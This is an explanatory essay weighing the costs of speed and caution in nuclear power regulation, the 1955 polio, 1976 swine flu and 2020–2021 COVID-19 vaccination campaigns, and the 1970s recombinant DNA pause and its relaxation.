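Coal smoke kills people every day, even when there is no accident. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in the *Lancet* in 2007 that each terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year, causes 24.6 deaths if it comes from hard coal, 2.8 from gas and 0.07 from nuclear power. The coal and gas figures are mostly deaths from air pollution in Europe, but also include mining and plant accidents.

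Nuclear power's death rate depends on how many deaths are attributed to Chernobyl, but it is lower than the rate for gas under each estimate considered here. The world's reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours. Counting 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima gives about 0.18 deaths per terawatt-hour. Using the top of Cardis's range for Chernobyl raises this to 0.4, a seventh of the rate for gas. Even Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 Chernobyl deaths gives a rate below 1.

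Modern coal plants with good filters are cleaner than the ones Markandya and Wilkinson studied, and their figures leave out the risks of nuclear waste and weapons. Estimates of deaths from fine smoke particles, like those from radiation, rest on extrapolation. These points reduce nuclear power's estimated safety advantage over gas more than its advantage over coal.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

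Germany closed 8 of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, prices and power plant output, and used it to predict which plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had mostly replaced the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from these deaths.

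The result depends on the claim that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the closures. If the closures sped up that investment, their true cost is smaller. Defenders of the policy point out that Germany's total coal output fell over the decade, but it would probably have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running.

The economists estimate that closing the eight reactors caused 1,100 deaths a year. To prevent that many deaths, the closures would have had to remove a 7% yearly chance of an accident that killed 16,000 people, or about one such accident every 15 years. The world has had one accident of that size in roughly 20,000 combined years of reactor operation, at a plant without a full containment structure.

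Japan shut down all its reactors within about a year of the Fukushima accident and burned imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions. Prices rose most in regions that had depended most on nuclear power, so Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared deaths across 21 large cities to estimate the effect of the increases. When prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Their 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, attributes at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The cities hold only 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure is probably higher.

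This evidence is weaker than the German study's. Officials were also urging people to save electricity in those years, and households that responded may have kept their homes colder regardless of price. World fuel prices were high too, so the shutdown did not cause the entire price increase. But cold does kill old people, and the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

### American orders and rules in 2025 and 2026

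In May 2025 President Trump signed one of several executive orders on nuclear power, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It sets a goal of 400 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2050, four times today's level, and argues that the commission has guarded against remote risks while ignoring the harm done by other fuels. The commission must decide whether to license a new reactor within 18 months, set a high bar for demanding design changes during construction, and reconsider its radiation rules.

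The NRC has since rewritten many of its rules. In March 2026 it finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In the autumn it let applicants rely on earlier approvals of the same design by the Energy or War Department, though they must still show that any changes to the design or site meet the NRC's requirements. Public hearings will now run alongside the technical review, and the NRC aims to finish most of them within about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

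Faster licensing helps if it replaces coal sooner, but licensing is the smaller part of the delay. The only two reactors the NRC has approved since 1978 that now sell power are at Vogtle in Georgia. Their review took about four years, but construction lasted until 2023 and 2024 and cost more than twice the original budget. Limiting changes during construction might save more time if companies complete and test their designs first. Trial reactors built for the Energy Department could be used for this testing, as long as the tests cover the size and conditions of the commercial plant.

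Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will now concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues. In 1966 the committee pressed the AEC on core melting in plants that were larger versions of a familiar design. "Emerging safety issues" remain within its scope, so whether it could take up a similar case under the new rule depends on how broadly the NRC reads that phrase. The order also told the NRC to cut staff, although it allowed the licensing teams to grow. If applications rise as the government hopes, reviewers could face the same overload as in the late 1960s, this time with fixed deadlines.

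The most disputed proposal, which the NRC made in July 2026, would drop operators' duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Operators must currently meet this duty and also keep doses below fixed limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for the public. A whole-body CT scan gives about 1 rem. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency nevertheless kept the linear no-threshold model, which the president's order had called unsound, because it found no better one ready for use.

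Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") to requiring drivers to obey the speed limit and also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Supporters of dropping the rule say that "reasonable" had come to mean "as low as possible", at great expense. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA has kept doses far below the limits, and that companies would lose the incentive to keep them there. In ABC News's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), an industry official says that plants would not let doses rise to the limits.

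The proposal would also let some workers receive 10 rem in a year if they stay under 25 rem in five years, the same total as five years at the present limit. On the linear model, a dose of 10 rem adds about a 1 in 200 chance of dying of cancer. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC also proposed raising the dose limits for radioactive releases from plants. These limits affect neighbours, who are not paid for their exposure.

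The NRC estimates that the change would save industry about $9.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of one reactor. It may help designers of new plants more than that figure suggests. But if small doses do some harm, as the NRC still assumes, companies should reduce them where that is cheap. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. At roughly five cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that is about $10 million for each death avoided, close to the value American agencies usually put on a life. Requiring companies to make any dose reduction that costs no more than this would be as clear as a speed limit and would keep the protection. The proposed rule could take effect early in 2027.

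### Two claims about the pace of nuclear power

Many historians and engineers believe the mistake was to scale up before gaining operating experience. The evidence supports this where financial costs are concerned. American utilities committed to dozens of large plants before anyone had run one, and they paid to learn the same lessons repeatedly. Speed alone was not the problem, since France built more than fifty reactors in about two decades, but it mostly repeated a few designs and started from one that American companies had already built.

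The claim explains the accidents less well. Before each of the three, someone had a warning and failed to act on it or pass it on. Building more slowly would have given those warnings more time to surface, but sharing a memo would have helped more at Three Mile Island than a ten-year pause. Rapid growth also saved lives wherever reactors replaced coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, assuming coal and gas would have taken its place.

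Others claim that the reaction to the accidents did more harm than the accidents themselves. For Fukushima this is very probably true. The evacuation and higher electricity prices killed thousands, while nearly all estimates put deaths from the radiation at a few hundred at most. Germany's reactor closures probably caused several thousand deaths by 2017 and avoided a much smaller expected number. Chernobyl is different because the accident itself may kill 4,000 to 16,000 people, or more, and moving people away from the most contaminated land protected some of them.

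The claim is weakest for nuclear power as a whole. American utilities had deferred 70 reactors by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, mainly because of money. Fear of accidents therefore cannot be blamed for every later death from coal that a reactor could have prevented. Cost overruns, which came largely from building too fast, may have kept more coal plants running than public alarm did.

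## Three mass vaccination campaigns run at speed

Vaccine makers can learn faster than reactor builders, because a trial can show within a year whether a vaccine protects people. Governments have sometimes then vaccinated millions within weeks, as the United States did against polio in 1955 and swine flu in 1976, and as many countries did against COVID-19 from December 2020. All three campaigns injured some of the people vaccinated. The polio and COVID-19 vaccines prevented far more harm than they caused, but the swine flu vaccine prevented almost no harm, because the epidemic never came.

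### The Salk trial

Polio is a viral infection that usually goes unnoticed but sometimes paralyses or kills. In 1952 it paralysed about 21,000 Americans, many of them children. Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, grew the virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde, so that it could no longer infect anyone but would still provoke immunity. *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists, describes how he expanded his tests from small trials near Pittsburgh in 1952 to a pilot study with 15,000 children the following year.

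The national trial began in April 1954 and used two designs. In some areas doctors vaccinated second-graders and compared them with unvaccinated children in the grades above and below. In others they randomly gave about 400,000 children either the vaccine or a dummy injection, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which. In the randomised areas, 33 of 200,745 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, against 115 of 201,229 who had the dummy injection. The vaccine prevented about 71% of paralytic cases.

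Another 339,000 children in the randomised areas had no injections, mostly because their parents had not agreed. Their rate of paralytic polio was lower than the placebo group's, at 36 cases per 100,000 compared with 57. This is probably because poorer families refused more often, and their children were more likely to have caught the virus as babies, while their mothers' antibodies still protected them. If researchers had compared vaccinated children with those whose parents refused, they would have estimated the vaccine's effectiveness at only 54%.

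Researchers announced the trial result on 12 April 1955, shortly before the summer polio season, and the government licensed the vaccine within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* reports that five companies, including Cutter Laboratories in California, had already made vaccine, expecting the trial to succeed.

### The Cutter incident

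On 25 April the US Public Health Service learned that a Chicago child had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. By the next evening it knew of five more cases, all in California. Some of these areas had no other known polio at the time, and the paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. On 27 April, fifteen days after licensing, the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall all its vaccine (US Public Health Service, *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, 1955).

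Officials knew of six cases when they ordered the recall. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall eventually counted 204 in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*. Of these people, 158 were paralysed and 11 died. Only 79 of the 204 had received the vaccine, while 105 were family contacts of vaccinated people and 20 were contacts in the wider community. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives slightly different totals, with 164 paralysed and 10 dead, and reports that the vaccine infected about 220,000 people. Paralysis usually appeared within two weeks of the injection, and relatives fell ill up to several weeks later, so the recall came too late to prevent most of the harm.

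The trial had shown that carefully made vaccine was safe, but not that several companies could make it reliably in bulk. Salk's method assumed that formaldehyde would kill a constant share of the remaining virus each day, so a few extra days would leave practically none. In large batches the killing sometimes slowed, probably because clumps of debris shielded some of the virus. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by the physician Paul Offit, notes that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process.

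A safety test can easily miss a few surviving virus particles. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a tester who samples the equivalent of 500 doses has a 61% chance of finding none, and a batch of 100,000 doses would then expose about 100 children. By the rule of three, the tester would have to sample about 3,000 doses to be 95% sure of finding the virus.

For the 1954 trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested every batch. In 1955 the government released most batches after only reading the manufacturers' records. Its own laboratory had finished tissue culture tests on about half the batches and monkey tests on six. Companies also had to submit records only for the batches they wanted to sell, so officials could not see how often other batches had failed. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen monkeys become paralysed after injections of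 Cutter's vaccine. She told her superior, but the committee that recommended licensing never heard about it.

The Surgeon General suspended the whole campaign on 7 May, after more than four million injections. The government began releasing batches again on 13 May under stricter testing rules. Langmuir and colleagues found no evidence against any batch released after that. Vaccine remained scarce for some time, partly because the new tests slowed production.

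Despite Cutter, the campaign probably prevented much more paralysis than it caused. In upstate New York that summer, paralytic polio struck 4.0 of every 100,000 vaccinated children aged six to ten and 20.9 of every 100,000 unvaccinated ones. The comparison was not randomized, but if the gap held for all of the roughly 5.4 million people vaccinated by late May, the vaccine prevented about 900 cases of paralysis that year, compared with 158 linked to Cutter.

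The government was right to start the campaign before the summer, but it should have tested the vaccine batches first. It had issued provisional rules for manufacturers in May 1954, and companies had stockpiled vaccine during the trial. With enough staff, the government's laboratory could have tested those batches before the trial result came in, and the campaign would have started at nearly the same time.

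### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 flu spread among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One of them died of a virus related to the one that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests indicated more than 200 recruits had caught the virus from one another. David Sencer directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in 1976, and Donald Millar ran its vaccination campaign. Hardly anyone under 50 had immunity, and delay had done harm before. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) reports that doctors had given only a quarter of the vaccine before the main outbreaks of the 1957 pandemic, which killed about 70,000 Americans.

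The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg later interviewed them for *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 study for the health secretary, and found that most had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20%. None of them argued for a number at the meeting. Sencer then recommended making enough vaccine for all 213 million Americans and vaccinating them before winter. President Ford announced the plan on 24 March.

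Even a 2% chance of a pandemic justified making the vaccine. The mild pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans, and the vaccine turned out to have a side effect that killed about 1 in 2 million people. If vaccination halved each person's risk of dying in a similar pandemic, vaccinating everyone would prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.6%. Nobody knew about the side effect in March, but 2% was fairly comfortably above that threshold.

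However, making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions with separate deadlines. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an order within about two weeks, before farmers slaughtered the roosters that fertilised the eggs. The injections could wait until the autumn. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, and nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that Sencer should have tied the injections to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

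Sencer's staff had rejected a stockpile because air travellers could spread flu across the country before people developed immunity, which takes about two weeks. The worry was reasonable, because the campaign never vaccinated more than about 6.4 million people in a week and at that rate would have needed nearly eight months to reach everyone. But an outbreak would probably have increased demand, and some sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned and finished a campaign in two months.

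By October the case for waiting was much stronger. For eight months, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four had developed symptoms, all minor. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen below 0.6%, the injections were likely to kill more people than they saved.

By then several choices had made it hard to change course. Ford had pledged enough vaccine for every American, so a retreat would have embarrassed him. Health officials had told him that a pandemic was possible but refused to estimate how likely it was, so they had no estimate to lower after a quiet summer. Manufacturers had also mixed swine flu vaccine with the ordinary flu vaccine intended for old and chronically ill people, so the government could not stop giving one without stopping the other. Sencer and Millar accept that a president's personal involvement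 makes a programme harder to modify or stop, but they maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake.

Injections began late, on 1 October, because manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government took on their liability for injuries. On 11 October three people over 70 died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the campaign. *Starting and Stopping*, another chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, quotes Millar explaining that on any day 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die anyway. The deaths were coincidental, and the states soon resumed vaccination. Officials had expected such deaths but had not warned the public, for fear of putting people off.

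The real side effect was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. It causes weakness that can spread to the breathing muscles, though most patients recover. In the third week of November a Minnesota doctor reported a case in a vaccinated patient. The CDC physician who took the call showed no interest, but more cases followed, and staff surveyed neurologists in eleven states. On 16 December the government suspended the campaign, which had vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks.

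Later research confirmed the link. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people, and put the added risk at just under 1 in 100,000. Thirty-two of the vaccinated patients died. A trial would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra case. Later flu vaccines have caused at most about one extra case per million, according to NEJM Clinician, so experience with other flu vaccines would not have revealed the danger either.

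Halting the swine flu campaign was right because there was no pandemic. During one, the vaccine's risk would have been worth taking. The halt also made the ordinary flu vaccine unavailable, because it was in the same combined doses. When ordinary flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in late January 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to release the combined vaccine for high-risk people. Hansen and Tickner count the campaign among only four confirmed false positives, but they do not think the original decision was obviously wrong.

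### COVID-19, 2020 to 2021

Developing a vaccine usually takes years, largely because companies finish each trial before planning the next and build production capacity only when approval looks likely. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December. Researchers had a head start from earlier work on related coronaviruses and on vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein.

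Companies saved most of the remaining time by overlapping the steps. Pfizer and BioNTech ran all three trial phases under one plan and began the main trial in July, about three months after the first volunteer received an early version. Regulators reviewed data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete file. The US government also committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines before any had been shown to work, so that factories could start early. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost money and nobody would have received the doses. Overlapping the trials did put volunteers at risk, because tens of thousands of them received injections before researchers had watched the first few dozen for long.

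The pandemic shortened the trials because infections were common, so researchers did not have to wait long for enough people to fall ill. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 43,000 people, and 8 in the vaccine group developed COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000, the figures were 11 and 185. The FDA asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, because most known vaccine injuries appear within about six weeks. The companies then offered the vaccine to volunteers in the placebo group. This was fair to the volunteers, but it ended the randomised comparison that could have measured slower effects.

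Surveillance after release found harms too rare to appear in the trials. AstraZeneca's vaccine occasionally caused dangerous blood clots combined with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. By the end of March 2021 Britain had recorded 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses, and in April it began offering people under 30 a different vaccine. American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April after six similar cases in nearly seven million doses, and resumed it ten days later with a warning. The mRNA vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, most often in young men. About 1 in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 developed it after a second Pfizer dose, and most recovered quickly.

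Estimates of the lives saved differ widely. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues' *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) simulated the epidemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. It estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, and 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues' *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved* (2025) estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, for a period almost four times as long. That is one death prevented per 5,400 doses, according to HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025).

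The length of the period cannot explain the gap, because the study covering the longer period has the smaller total. The studies differ mainly in what they assume would have happened without vaccines. Watson's simulation lets the virus spread through unvaccinated populations while people and governments behave as they actually did. Without vaccines, many people would have stayed more cautious, so the estimate is probably too high. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that infections were less deadly and focused on the direct protection of vaccinated people. This leaves out people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated, so their estimate may be too low. A third model, in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, estimated that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by November 2021. Even 1.4 million deaths prevented is far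 more than the number the vaccines are known to have caused.

### A three-month delay against a rare side effect

Suppose a government in the middle of an epidemic could vaccinate 10 million people now or wait three months. The deaths caused by waiting equal the number of people times the chance of infection in those months, the chance that an infection kills, and the share of deaths the vaccine prevents. The deaths caused by a side effect equal the number of people times the chance of the side effect and the chance that it kills. The table uses round figures close to those for COVID-19 and the AstraZeneca clots.

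| | 10 million people over 60 | 10 million people in their twenties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection in three months | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an infection kills | 1% | 0.01% |
| Share of deaths the vaccine prevents | 90% | 90% |
| **Deaths from the delay** | **9,000** | **90** |
| Chance of the side effect | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Chance that the side effect kills | 20% | 20% |
| **Deaths from the side effect** | **20** | **40** |

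For people over 60, the delay causes 450 times as many deaths as the side effect. For people in their twenties, the two death tolls are close, and if the chance of infection falls to 2%, the delay causes 18 deaths and the side effect 40. Britain's decision to offer younger people another vaccine fits this pattern, especially as infections there had fallen sharply by April 2021.

Under the same assumptions, a side effect that killed a fifth of those it struck would have to affect about 1 in 220 people over 60 before it did more harm than delaying vaccination. Pfizer's trial vaccinated nearly 22,000 people, so by the rule of three it could exclude unseen harms more common than about 1 in 7,200. It had therefore ruled out any quick side effect bad enough to justify making people over 60 wait, although it included few very frail people. For people in their twenties, the break-even point is about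 1 in 22,000, which the trial was too small to exclude.

The table also overstates the benefit of delay, because waiting prevents side effects only if somebody discovers them in the meantime. Watching the same 22,000 volunteers for another three months would probably not have revealed a clotting disorder that strikes 1 in 100,000, since there was an 80% chance that none of them would ever develop it. Officials could find it only by vaccinating many more people and monitoring them carefully.

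### When speed was defensible

Delaying a vaccine leads to more deaths only if the disease is already spreading or will very probably spread. Polio returned every summer and COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, but in October 1976 a swine flu epidemic was still only a possibility. Stockpiling the vaccine at that point would have kept most of its benefit without exposing 45 million people to an unknown risk.

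A large trial supports fast deployment only of the product it tested. Salk's trial vaccinated more than 420,000 children, about twenty times as many people as Pfizer's, but it used batches that three laboratories had checked. The children who received Cutter's vaccine in effect got a different product. A company that scales up quickly therefore has to keep testing the product it makes.

Doctors detected the harms quickly because they began within weeks and looked unusual. Paralysis in the injected limb, Guillain-Barré syndrome and clots with low platelets all stood out, unlike rofecoxib's heart attacks. None of these campaigns would have detected a slow harm. In 1960 scientists found that some polio vaccine, including Salk's, contained SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. By then millions of Americans had received contaminated doses. The virus came from the monkey kidney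 cells used to make the vaccine, and formaldehyde had not reliably killed it. Later studies have found no clear rise in cancer among the recipients, but nobody could have known that in 1955.

The ability to stop using a vaccine was most useful when officials had an alternative. In 1955 the government could recall one company's vaccine while others continued, and in 2021 Britain could switch younger people to another vaccine. In 1976 officials had a single programme and no second vaccine to offer, so a pause they described as temporary ended the campaign for nearly everyone.

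## Recombinant DNA: a pause that was lifted in steps

SV40, the monkey virus that contaminated early polio vaccine, also led scientists to stop some of their own experiments before anyone was hurt. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40 to DNA from bacteria. He might then have put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. That June Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, because SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. Berg could not be sure that his staff would be safe, so he put off inserting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

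### Joining genes from different organisms

DNA is the molecule that carries genes, and *recombinant DNA* is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes the usual method:

1. Researchers take a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, out of a bacterium.
2. They cut the ring open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever it meets a particular sequence.
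3. They cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog, with the same enzyme and mix the two. The cut ends stick together, so some rings close up with a piece of frog DNA inside.
4. They put the ring back into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

The added piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA. Researchers can grow billions of copies of one gene this way, and the bacterium may also make the protein that the gene encodes.

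By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in California had used the method to put antibiotic resistance genes into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about it at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Other laboratories soon wanted plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some planned the same tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up.

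In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the eleven signers feared that a harmful gene could spread from a laboratory to the public. They acknowledged that they had few data and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

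An outbreak of resistant bacteria would probably have appeared within weeks, but a cancer caused by virus genes might have taken decades to appear, as cancers caused by asbestos do. Bacteria also multiply, so nobody could have recalled them as officials recalled Cutter's polio vaccine. These were good reasons to look for the hazard before going ahead. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

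### The Asilomar meeting

Berg and his colleagues then invited about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, to a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists and a few lawyers also came. Donald Fredrickson, who later in 1975 became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, recounts the arguments in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed that the work carried no hazard at all.

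On the third evening the lawyers described how an injured worker could sue and which government agencies might step in. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning they approved resuming most experiments with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues proposed that precautions should match the estimated risk, start strict and change as knowledge improved. They set out four levels of physical containment, each adding to the one before.

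| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers could assess and expected to be tiny | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
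| High | Organisms that could do severe damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste |

The meeting's main new idea was *biological containment*, the use of bacteria and plasmids that can barely survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues thought it could cut the hazard by many orders of magnitude. They still advised against a few experiments altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of bacteria that made harmful products.

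An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the following day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These named physical containment levels P1 to P4 and biological levels EK1 to EK3, after K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size, and about 100,000 would survive a 10-litre spill. Weakened bacteria therefore worked best when combined with small volumes and careful handling.

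### The fight in Cambridge

The scientists had settled the rules largely among themselves, and people living near their laboratories objected. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend all P3 and P4 work. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

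The outcome suggests that lay people can judge such a question if they have time and hear both sides. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the extra rules did not drive the industry away.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, by Talbot's count, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Without a law, the guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, although most companies chose to follow them.

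### The evidence for each relaxation

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about the E. coli strain K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a disease-causing germ. Researchers had been growing the strain in laboratories since the 1920s, and it no longer settled in the human gut. Causing an epidemic also takes many genes working together, and an experiment usually added no more than one.

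Some of this evidence had been available much earlier. Two British bacteriologists told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 seldom passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson later conceded that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have brought in experts on infection. Roy Curtiss, an American microbiologist who had asked for tighter limits in response to the 1974 letter, also came to think K-12 was safe after two years of trying to build a weaker version.

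NIH scientists meanwhile planned to test the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. Opponents sued to block the test, but a federal court let it proceed in March 1978. The researchers reported in 1979 that mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not catch the virus. Talbot and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) both list the relaxations that followed the Falmouth meeting.

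| Date | Change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most experiments, and no rules for the safest | Falmouth meeting, with later meetings on viruses and plant diseases |
| January 1980 | Still lower containment for many K-12 experiments, with local committees replacing much of the NIH's review | The mouse tests |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most K-12 experiments | Further years of use without a known injury |
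| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH money | The same safety record |

K-12 was the host in about 80% of studies, so the 1981 exemption covered most of the field. The exemption rested partly on eight years without an injury, a record too short to rule out a slow cancer. The Falmouth evidence was more persuasive because, if the bacteria cannot live in people, nobody receives the long exposure that a slow harm would need.

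In October 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by *E. coli*, the first drug produced with recombinant DNA.

### Was the pause worth it?

Admirers of Asilomar regard it as a model of responsible pacing. The scientists acted on an early warning, began with strict limits and relaxed them as evidence came in, which is staged deployment applied to research. The pause lasted only seven months. The National Library of Medicine cites Berg's later view that common rules helped the work move forward safely and calmed the public. But no real hazard tested the rules, so their success doesn't show that they would have contained one. By 1976, Fredrickson writes, the voluntary agreements were losing their influence over scientists, and the NIH came to enforce the rules mainly through its control of funding.

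Others regard the pause and the guidelines as a false alarm that delayed research by some years. Fredrickson describes the guidelines as practically frozen for two and a half years after 1976, partly because the NIH had included no procedure for revising them. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination with rat DNA ruined the work. The company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead, which put its work under looser rules, and succeeded that year.

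The delay probably caused few deaths among people with diabetes, who already had insulin from pigs and cows. The delay in growth hormone is more worrying. Doctors were still extracting it from the glands of corpses in the early 1980s, and more than a hundred people in France died of a brain disease after receiving contaminated hormone, mostly between 1983 and 1985. An earlier version made in bacteria might have saved some of them, though nobody knows how much the guidelines delayed it.

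In his 1991 essay Fredrickson argues that people judging Asilomar should avoid hindsight about both the hazards that never appeared and the benefits that did. By that standard the seven-month pause was sound, because it held up only a small number of laboratories while scientists considered a harm that might have been irreversible. The slow relaxation is harder to defend, because eighteen months passed between the Falmouth meeting and the revised guidelines, and the NIH could have avoided much of that delay by writing a timetable for review into the original rules.

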